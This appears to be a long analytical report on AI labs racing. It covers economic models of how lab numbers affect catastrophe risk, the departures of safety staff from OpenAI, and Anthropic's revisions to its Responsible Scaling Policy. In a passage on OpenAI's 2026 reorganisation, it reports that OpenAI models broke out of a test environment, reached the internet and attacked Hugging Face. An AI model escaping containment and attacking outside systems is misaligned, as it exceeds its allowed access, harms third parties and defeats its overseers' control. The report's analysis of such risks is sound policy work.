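- The lab's chance of the prize rises by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by Π, and dividing by the Π/N + B that the lab already expects to own, gives a proportional gain of κ(N−1)Π/[N(Π+NB)].

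The labs stop speeding up when the cost equals the gains. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N−1)Π/(Π+NB)

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay would cut the hazard by at least the hurdle. If one rule set the same speed for every lab, the hurdle would be just r, or 0.25% a month, because one of the labs would win the prize at any speed and none could ignore the danger to the others.

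An extra lab raises both parts of the hurdle, because each lab bears a smaller fraction of the danger it causes and has one more rival to take the prize from. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times the business each lab keeps anyway (Π = 3B). The hurdle is then 0.5% + 4.5% = 5.0% a month for two labs, 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.3% for three, and 1.0% + 9.6% = 10.6% for four.

| Labs | Hurdle (a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
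|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three racing labs would spend exactly half their computing power on research. The row for three labs is therefore an assumption, and only the rows for two and four are results.

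The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If three racing labs face a 25% chance of catastrophe to begin with, their hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. If a head start matters half as much, the three labs' risk is 49% instead of 75%. If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes labs settle on 50% research. The hurdle rises with the number of labs for any positive values of r, κ, Π and B, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

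In the main scenario, the third lab adds no hazard of its own, because Gan divides the same total hazard among however many labs there are. All the extra risk comes from labs racing harder. Gan also tried assuming that each new lab adds its own hazard. Labs then don't necessarily race harder when another one joins, but the total risk still rises with each lab added, from one lab to five.

### How much safety would make up for a third lab?

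In Gan's model, if each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety, the third lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. If all three labs use 10%, the risk is 67.5%. If they use 25%, it is 53.6%, about the same as with two labs at 5%.

As a rough comparison, these two results suggest that a third lab in this scenario would have to get the whole industry, including its rivals, to spend five times as much on safety to cancel out the effect of its own arrival. Gan does not make this comparison, and it is not an estimate of Anthropic's actual effect.

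Labs race harder when they face less danger, which reduces the benefit of extra safety spending. When safety takes 25%, the three labs put the remaining 75% into capability research and leave nothing for serving customers. A real company couldn't do that for long because it needs revenue from customers, which the model leaves out of the labs' payoff. Real labs might therefore race less hard.

The model also leaves out what supporters of breakaway labs care about most, a lab's influence on its rivals. All the labs in it are identical and their safety effort is fixed, so none of them can invent a safeguard that takes less effort, publish a policy that others copy, or embarrass a rival into testing more. Someone who thinks Anthropic did these things can accept Gan's algebra and still conclude that the company reduced the risk. But they would have to show that rivals' behaviour changed a lot,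 and the safety policies that other companies adopted are weak evidence of that.

### What can one careful lab do?

Gan does allow one lab to move at a different speed. In one case, one of three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the share that a common rule would set for everyone. That lab still finishes in 69 months, because its computing power doubles every six months. Its rivals cut their share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three labs made the same cut, the risk would be 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves 27% of the benefit of the common rule. A milder cut achieves a similar proportion. If one lab drops to 10%, its rivals drop to 46% and the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if everyone dropped to 10%.

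Even a third lab that has almost stopped doing research raises the risk slightly above the 53% for two labs. This is partly an artefact of how Gan counts hazard. With three labs, each rival bears only a third of the danger it causes instead of half, however little the third lab does. If each lab instead added its own danger, a third lab that hardly did any research would add very little risk. How much risk a new lab adds depends heavily on how fast it goes.

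When one lab takes a small step back, its rivals slow down if Π/B, the ratio of the prize to the business a lab keeps anyway, is greater than N(N−2), where N is the number of labs. They speed up if it is smaller. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the threshold is three, which is exactly the ratio Gan uses, so a small step back has no effect on the others. With four, the threshold rises to eight. One careful lab has less influence over the others' speed as the number of labs grows.

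Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about a single careful firm. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed and the risk rises. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Convincing rivals is hard, because a company can drop a voluntary promise.

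Anthropic fits neither model exactly. In Gan's model, the new lab brings its own computing power, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed. Anthropic's founders took scarce talent from OpenAI but then raised a great deal of new money.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". AI executives who warn about the technology while building it reason in a similar way. A founder can be right that staying out would change little, but starting a lab still adds a firm to a race that is worse for everyone because so many firms are in it.

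The closest thing in the paper to a safety-minded new lab is a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. The paper finds that such a project could offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private firms to be more careful. Unlike Anthropic, a government project wouldn't have to please investors or win customers to stay in the race.

A new lab may add more risk if its technology resembles its rivals'. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy a risky AI system too early, and that this is more likely the more alike their technologies are. Breakaway labs usually start with much the same technology as the lab they left. The paper also finds that competition can have the opposite effect, with firms holding back so that they can learn from a rival that deploys first.

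### The White House accord

The industry's latest attempt at a common standard is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company agreed to have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

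The accord would fill some gaps if the companies carried it out, since most of the published safety frameworks earned no credit for internal audit. But it has no penalties, and the companies say only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

Gan expects it to have no effect on the pace, because it doesn't limit how fast labs develop their models, and each lab would still gain as much as before by speeding up. The audits could reduce the risk by getting labs to do more safety work, but even the fivefold increase in safety spending would leave three racing labs with a 53.6% risk. With a common rule on research as well, the risk would be 4.1%. Gan did not model how well the audits would work, so if an auditor persuaded a board to stop a dangerous release, that would be an extra benefit.

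All three labs would also want to break a voluntary agreement to go at the slow common pace. At that pace, another month of delay would cut the hazard by only 0.25%, while a lab that thinks only of itself needs a cut of 8.3% to justify the delay. Gan finds that a rule has to bind every lab.

Complete openness would also slow the race in this model. If every lab published its discoveries about AI capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would share fully in the danger added by each lab's research. The labs would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab both favour open publication, but releasing a finished model's weights discloses much less than publishing every discovery immediately. Gan notes that real releases come with a delay, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what the labs publish.

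### When rivals hold back without a rule

Gan's labs choose one speed and keep to it, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, so one can slow down because it expects the other to do the same. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger until the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

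Profits grow at α − β if both firms race but at only g(α − β) if both keep pace with safety, so the firms give up (1 − g)(α − β) in growth by being careful. When the danger from racing, expressed as a constant hazard, is smaller than this, the firms make more money if both race than if both keep pace with safety.

Caution also has to survive the temptation to cheat, and the outcome depends on the size of the danger:

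- When the danger is low, the firms race.
- When it is moderate, both racing and pacing are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- When it is high, racing is no longer stable and pacing is.

A company that wants to lead by example has the best chance in the moderate range, because a firm convinced that its rival will hold back has good reason to hold back too. But the model has only two firms, so it can't show whether a third would make it easier or harder for them to trust each other to hold back.

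In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, which supports the case for a lab that publishes its safety research for everyone to use. In Gan's model, more productive safety research leads racing labs to speed up, and they lose between 26% and 34% of the gain. The results differ mainly because firms can react to each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Gan's.

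*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion about high danger. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms rush to deploy AI even though they expect to lose by doing so. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything, so a firm that holds back gives up almost all the value even if no disaster happens. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms keep earning profits while they hold back, which gives them something to protect. Much of the disagreement about whether fear will restrain AI companies comes from different assumptions about how much the runner-up can expect to earn. The revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that second place has been worth a lot so far, although that could change if one company's AI began to improve itself much faster than the others'.

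Trust matters as well. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms decide when to stop developing the technology, and neither knows whether the other would stop in response. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the results in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. If Shaya Zarkesh is right that Anthropic's attitude to its rivals has made them hostile, that attitude has also made it harder for the firms to agree to stop.

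These models also reach different conclusions about openness between rivals. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race gets more dangerous the more the teams know about one another's abilities. In their model, teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so a team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety. When firms can respond, visibility can help. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In *Racing to Ruin*, better information makes it safer to stop first but also more tempting to wait until the other firm has stopped, so a small increase in transparency can make things worse, even though a large one helps.

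### What people did in a race experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played in pairs, each acting as a lab. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe choices raised a player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

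The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. People in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as people in the 60% group, and a separate measure of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions players made from the second round on.

The clearest pattern was that people responded to their opponent. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it, other things being equal. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

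The evidence for the title's claim, about falling behind, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out the players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, a lead did not lower the odds of choosing it again, and the estimates point slightly the other way. The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to test them.

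If the patterns hold up, they have mixed implications for a lab like Anthropic. A rival who plays safe makes safe play more likely, but one who pulls ahead may make it less likely. OpenAI's reactions to Claude suggest that companies also hurry when they fear being overtaken. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger among AI companies. Its setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt careful companies, and no third player joined the race.

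## What happened to safety work at the labs the founders left?

When Anthropic's founders left, OpenAI lost about a dozen people who worried about safety. Several were senior, and they were no longer there to argue with Sam Altman. If they had stayed, they might have won some of the disputes that followed, or lost them all. Most models of an AI race leave out this loss because they treat a new lab only as an addition to the field.

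### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman examined this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people stay and argue for longer. Economists had mostly studied exit, because they expected companies to improve when customers switched to a competitor. Hirschman had seen this fail in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed bad even though it was losing freight to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, switched first. The railway could rely on public money, so losing their business hardly affected it.

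Applied to the staff of an AI lab, his argument leads to several predictions:

- The people who care most about safety will leave first, so the lab will hear fewer objections and may get worse faster.
- Managers will listen to people who could leave, but a threat to resign stops working once someone carries it out.
- If there is a good alternative nearby, people will give up arguing sooner.
- Managers who find their critics tiresome may be glad to lose them.

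Hirschman also pointed out that people cannot fully leave some organisations. Parents who move their children to a private school still live among people educated in state schools. Likewise, a researcher who quits an AI lab still lives with whatever the lab builds. Hirschman thought the real choice for people in that position is between arguing from inside and arguing from outside.

OpenAI's staff have won one big dispute by threatening to leave, and it was over Altman's return. After the board fired him in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and the board gave in within days. Anthropic's founders had left almost three years earlier. Had they stayed, a dozen more people would hardly have changed the count, but they included some of OpenAI's most respected researchers, and their support might have helped the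 directors, who had few allies on the staff.

### Superalignment

OpenAI kept working on safety after the Amodeis left. It hired Jan Leike from DeepMind to lead its research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. In July 2023 it put Leike and Ilya Sutskever in charge of a new team, Superalignment, meant to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. According to Lawfare, OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, a serious commitment for a company whose main expense is computing.

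The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI never gave it the resources it had promised, according to a Fortune investigation cited in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024). Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team almost immediately. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He also said his team had been "struggling for compute".

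Leike had argued for change inside OpenAI before he left, and he kept arguing in public afterward. But he lost little by leaving. By the end of the month he had joined Anthropic in a job that sounded almost identical to his old one, and said he would "continue the superalignment mission." Without Anthropic he would have had fewer places to do the same research. He might have argued with OpenAI's leaders for longer, and might also have spent another year without enough computing power.

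OpenAI had also required departing employees to sign strict non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company backed down after journalists exposed the terms that same month.

More people followed Leike. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that spring, told Fortune (2024) in August that of about 30 people who had been working on AGI safety, only about 16 remained. Those who left included John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who went to Anthropic. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving in an organised walkout. His figures are one former employee's estimate and depend on whom he counted as working on AGI safety, but the people he named were well known in the field.

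Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Miles Brundage, who led a team advising on how ready OpenAI and society were for AGI, also left in October 2024. OpenAI disbanded his team as well.

### Reorganisation in 2026

OpenAI had set up another team, called mission alignment, in September 2024, on the day Mira Murati announced she was leaving. Its job, unlike Superalignment's, was to promote the company's mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that the company had moved the team's seven members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam said the team's research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, and OpenAI said the members were still doing similar work. Closing the team probably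 mattered less for technical research than closing Superalignment had.

The changes that summer affected the people who test models before release. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July after a reorganisation that WIRED first reported. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, a vice president of research who already led alignment work, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026). Achiam left the same month after almost nine years. He gave no specific reason but said that the world now knew what AI could do and that he could pursue the mission outside a frontier lab, according to 吕's *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (2026). The head of ethics and a former leader of safety teams also left that summer.

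These exits were part of a larger turnover at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the company lost its second-in-command, its former chief operating officer and its chief revenue officer within about a month. One source called the executive departures a long-overdue clearing out of poor performers. Counting only the safety staff who left would overstate how much of the turnover had to do with safety.

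In July it emerged that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who said the models may have reached a risk level at which OpenAI's own policy called for a temporary halt. Weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

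*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies breaking up the team, called Preparedness. OpenAI says the team still exists, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that responsibility is now divided by subject. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved after about five months to a narrower job on AI systems that improve themselves.

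The Next Web also gives the case for the change, which is that engineers may never read a central risk team's warnings, while specialists who work alongside them see problems earlier. The disadvantage is that the people judging a model may now report to managers who want to launch it. In August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached the level that the company calls critical. Whoever made that decision, the company could still act on a bad test result after the reorganisation.

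### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026, after three and a half years. He had led the work on the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (程, 2026) says these reports usually run to dozens of pages and that Robinson was the main author of the second version of the Preparedness Framework. So he had written much of what outsiders read to judge OpenAI's safety.

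In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026) but that this approach no longer works as AI becomes more capable, citing the company's failure to stop its models going rogue during testing. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him praising his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He blamed the sprint from one launch to the next. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants by planning slowly and building in "layers of redundancy" (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026), so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

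The nuclear experts made nearly the same complaint in 1991, when they warned that good procedures are not enough if people apply them mechanically. Robinson, who had written the procedures, left because of the culture around them.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the same week, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. That is some evidence that its safeguards worked, but Robinson was asking for more than a final test that catches a dangerous model, since the models that attacked Hugging Face did their damage before any launch.

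Robinson's resignation is also a good example of Hirschman's voice from outside. J. Nathan Matias (2026), who knows him, wrote that people should take notice when someone so pragmatic decides that a problem is "too endemic to solve from the inside". Many more people have read Robinson's essay than would have heard him object in a meeting, but OpenAI has lost an employee who knew where its safety reports were weak.

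### Where the staff went

The best-known figures on movement between labs come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in its own large database. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

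These numbers support much weaker conclusions than people often draw from them. Nolan gives the ratios without the number of moves behind them, so eight to one could mean 80 people against 10, or 16 against 2. It is also unclear whether SignalFire adjusted for company size. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, and an engineer at either company was equally likely to switch to the other, three people would move to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. A company that is hiring quickly also gains people from many employers. Career databases usually rely on public profiles, which people may update late or not at all.

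The figures cover engineers in general, and few engineers at any of these companies work on safety. Nolan mentions other reasons to choose Anthropic, including more freedom for researchers, flexible work and Claude's popularity among programmers. A programmer who moved because Claude was the better coding tool would count the same in the ratio as Leike.

DeepMind's figures show why the ratio is a poor measure of harm. DeepMind lost engineers to Anthropic at a steeper ratio than OpenAI did, yet it kept its recent hires almost as well as Anthropic did. This may be partly because DeepMind reportedly stops some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months while still paying their salaries. OpenAI's 67% retention rate was close to Meta's, so it was not unusual for a large technology company.

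There is no count of safety staff who changed labs, only well-known cases, and not all of them moved in the same direction. Leike and Schulman moved to Anthropic, but Schulman left within months for Thinking Machines Lab, which Lilian Weng, another of OpenAI's safety leaders, had already joined. Scandinaro went from Anthropic to OpenAI. Barret Zoph, a researcher, left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab in late 2024, returned in early 2026 and left again five months later, by which time he was head of enterprise sales (Fortune, 2026). By July 2026, several more former OpenAI employees had moved to Anthropic (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*).

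### When one company collects the worriers

If people who worry about AI tend to gather at Anthropic, the effect on the industry's safety depends on where each of them can do the most good. A researcher who joins hundreds of like-minded colleagues there adds only a little capacity, but at OpenAI the same researcher might be the only person in a launch meeting who objects. Objecting does little good if managers always overrule it, though, and at Anthropic the researcher may get enough computing power to do research that every lab can read. Leike's move to Anthropic probably led to more alignment research overall but less argument inside OpenAI.

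The sorting can also reinforce itself. Once a company has a reputation for caution, cautious graduates apply there first, and the other labs hire from those who are left. Managers at those labs hear fewer objections and come to think of the current pace as normal. Nobody has measured this, but more than 60 OpenAI employees publicly backed Anthropic's limits on military use in February 2026, which suggests that the sorting hasn't gone very far.

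Concentrating safety staff at one company also makes the industry depend more on that company. If Anthropic weakens its own standards, many of the people who would have resisted a similar change elsewhere will be working for it. Anthropic also loses safety staff over principle. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher there, resigned in February 2026, writing of "pressures to set aside what matters most". In the same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.

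### Evidence that OpenAI's safety work held up

OpenAI's published safety work has grown while its safety teams kept breaking up. It extended its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and it publishes a long risk evaluation with almost every major model. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI above every other company, including Anthropic, for risk assessment in its AI Safety Index. The reviewers praised its broad range of tests and varied outside testers. They also credited its regular reports on how it disrupts malicious uses of its models, and its calls for international institutions that could slow development when necessary.

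The same reviewers wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the risks of its models. They also recommended that it evaluate models before using them widely inside the company. They criticised OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the ranking did not reflect the attack on Hugging Face or the summer's departures.

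Competition for staff could explain some of the improvement. Lazzaro argued in 2024 that a lab's safety record might become as important to recruits as pay, and that Anthropic had been the main beneficiary so far. If so, OpenAI would have to treat its safety researchers better to keep them. Its retreat over the non-disparagement agreements and its hiring of Scandinaro from a rival with a reputation for caution fit this idea. But when Safe Superintelligence tried to recruit OpenAI's researchers, OpenAI reportedly offered them retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and in some cases $20 million or more in extra shares, neither of which gives researchers more say over what the company launches.

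It seems most likely that since 2023 OpenAI has become better at testing its models and publishing the results, while its safety staff have lost influence over decisions. The evidence for that loss of influence comes mostly from people who resigned, and satisfied employees rarely write publicly about their employer. Still, Leike and Robinson did different jobs and left more than two years apart, and both blamed the priority OpenAI gave to launching products.

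### Cause or symptom?

At OpenAI, the best-documented case, safety work declined before the departures. When Leike resigned, the Superalignment team was short of the computing power OpenAI had promised it, and he had long been arguing about priorities. Heidecke left after a reorganisation. Robinson resigned after the Hugging Face attack, during a series of launches that he considered too fast.

The departures then did further damage. OpenAI could neglect Superalignment while Sutskever and Leike were there, but abolishing a team led by a co-founder would have been embarrassing. It disbanded the team within days of their leaving. Brundage's team ended the same way. As Hirschman would predict, decline drove out the people who objected, and their absence made further decline easier.

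The 2020 departures fit this pattern less well. OpenAI replaced the people it lost and, two and a half years later, made a bigger commitment to safety research than it had made while they were there. It broke that commitment only after ChatGPT had turned the company into a fast-growing consumer business. Dario Amodei had already lost trust in the people above him, so he probably could not have stopped the change by staying, though he might have delayed some of it.

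Anthropic may have affected safety work at OpenAI more by competing with it than by taking its staff. In the summer of 2026, when the safety teams were changing hands, Greg Brockman was rebuilding OpenAI's leadership to try to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses, according to Axios. Altman had told employees to drop side projects and concentrate on the core business. So some of the pressure that Robinson blamed for OpenAI's haste came from a company whose founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it was careless.

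## Did Anthropic keep its safety commitments as it grew?

Anthropic came under the same pressure to launch products that David Robinson blamed for OpenAI's haste. When it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, its best model was clearly weaker than GPT-4. By the time its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, it was one of the companies setting the industry's pace.

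In those three years Anthropic met the hardest requirement it had spelled out in detail, and dropped others that it decided it could not meet alone. It also turned down a powerful customer. Nine months after giving up its implied promise to pause, it still chose to delay a model.

### The pause commitment and its escape clause

The RSP required Anthropic to have certain safeguards ready before it trained or released a model that reached a capability threshold, and to stop if it didn't. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless Anthropic had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

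Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic widened a footnoted exception to its promise to pause. At first it could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, so a single less careful competitor could release it from the promise. Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate in that case.

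Few people outside the company seem to have read it that way. One persistent critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees called the RSP binding and contrasted it with the alleged promise not to push the frontier, which many of them denied Anthropic had ever made. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

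### The safeguards of May 2025

The first serious test of the policy came when Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. The company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without proof that the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the RSP before joining Anthropic full-time in January 2025, believes the company would not have managed this without something like the policy. The filters needed work from many teams that had other priorities. Engineers had to build them into the systems that run Claude and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the partners that resell Claude to run the same filters. Anthropic also published a report on the safeguards, and Karnofsky noticed that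 colleagues who wanted to relax a rule remembered that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he is hardly neutral, though he also says he isn't sure the filters were worth the effort.

The other half of ASL-3, protecting the model's weights from theft, went less smoothly. According to Karnofsky, people inside the company disagreed about what the standard meant. The looser reading was achievable but undemanding, and the stricter one was unrealistic. About a week before the safeguards took effect, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders it had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a hostile state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet.

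A milder case came earlier, in October 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had skipped basic methods of drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area had not been set up to show the promised sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous, which is probably right. It then doubled the permitted gap between tests to six months, saying that a rushed schedule made the tests worse.

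### What version 3 changed

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. It argued that if it stopped development while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5, the levels for more dangerous models, so loosely that it could easily comply, but it decided that this would undermine the policy's intent.

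The main differences, in Williams and Freund's comparison, are as follows:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Implied promise to pause | No such promise |
| ASL-3 protection against chemical and biological weapons | Required, subject to the escape clause | Required whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation to the whole industry |
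| AI that can automate AI research | A written case that Anthropic has made the risks acceptable | Work towards Anthropic's published goals |
| Stronger safeguards in future | Start high, and go lower if rivals don't match them | Start lower, and go higher if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |

Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for what it removed. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, estimates the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones that pose significant extra risk, and explains why the company went ahead with them.

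Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also devotes an appendix to promises about its rivals. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard works better than its own, it will make a significant effort to match it, provided the cost is similar. This makes the race to the top a written rule for cases where Anthropic is behind.

### Was it right to drop the promise?

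Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says nobody designed RSPs to bring about a voluntary pause. In 2023 ARC Evals had suggested that companies leave themselves some flexibility in case reckless competitors rushed ahead. Karnofsky wishes the first RSP had not looked so much like a promise to pause alone.

Karnofsky's main argument is about incentives. Anthropic's leaders thought that models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years. Most people understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its models from the best state hackers, and Karnofsky sees no way to do that so soon without stopping development, possibly for years. Staff would be under pressure to find that a model fell just short of a threshold if they knew that an honest finding that it had crossed one would halt the company. He also doubts that anyone would have been alarmed if Anthropic had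 stopped on its own, and thinks that it would have looked deluded and that rivals close behind would have seen an opening.

Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025. That May, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still contained the "public commitment" wording. A company can debate a policy internally while still following it, but people who relied on the commitment for the next nine months did not know that one of the policy's main advisers wanted to drop that promise.

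Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but warmed to it as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have paused as promised, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

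The critics' objections are still substantial. A pause would have been a believable warning to governments. A report that admits to unacceptable risk will not have the same effect if the company launches the model anyway. If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should also lobby harder for regulation than it had been. The critics note that it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or required the board to approve the most capable models, neither of which would have been much of a burden. Outsiders review the Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances, so for now Anthropic mostly assesses itself.

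Honesty is a good reason for a company to withdraw a promise it doesn't intend to keep. But the old wording also helped people with little power. An employee could quote it to a manager who wanted to launch early, and a journalist could quote it after the launch. A Roadmap goal that Anthropic calls non-binding is much less useful to them.

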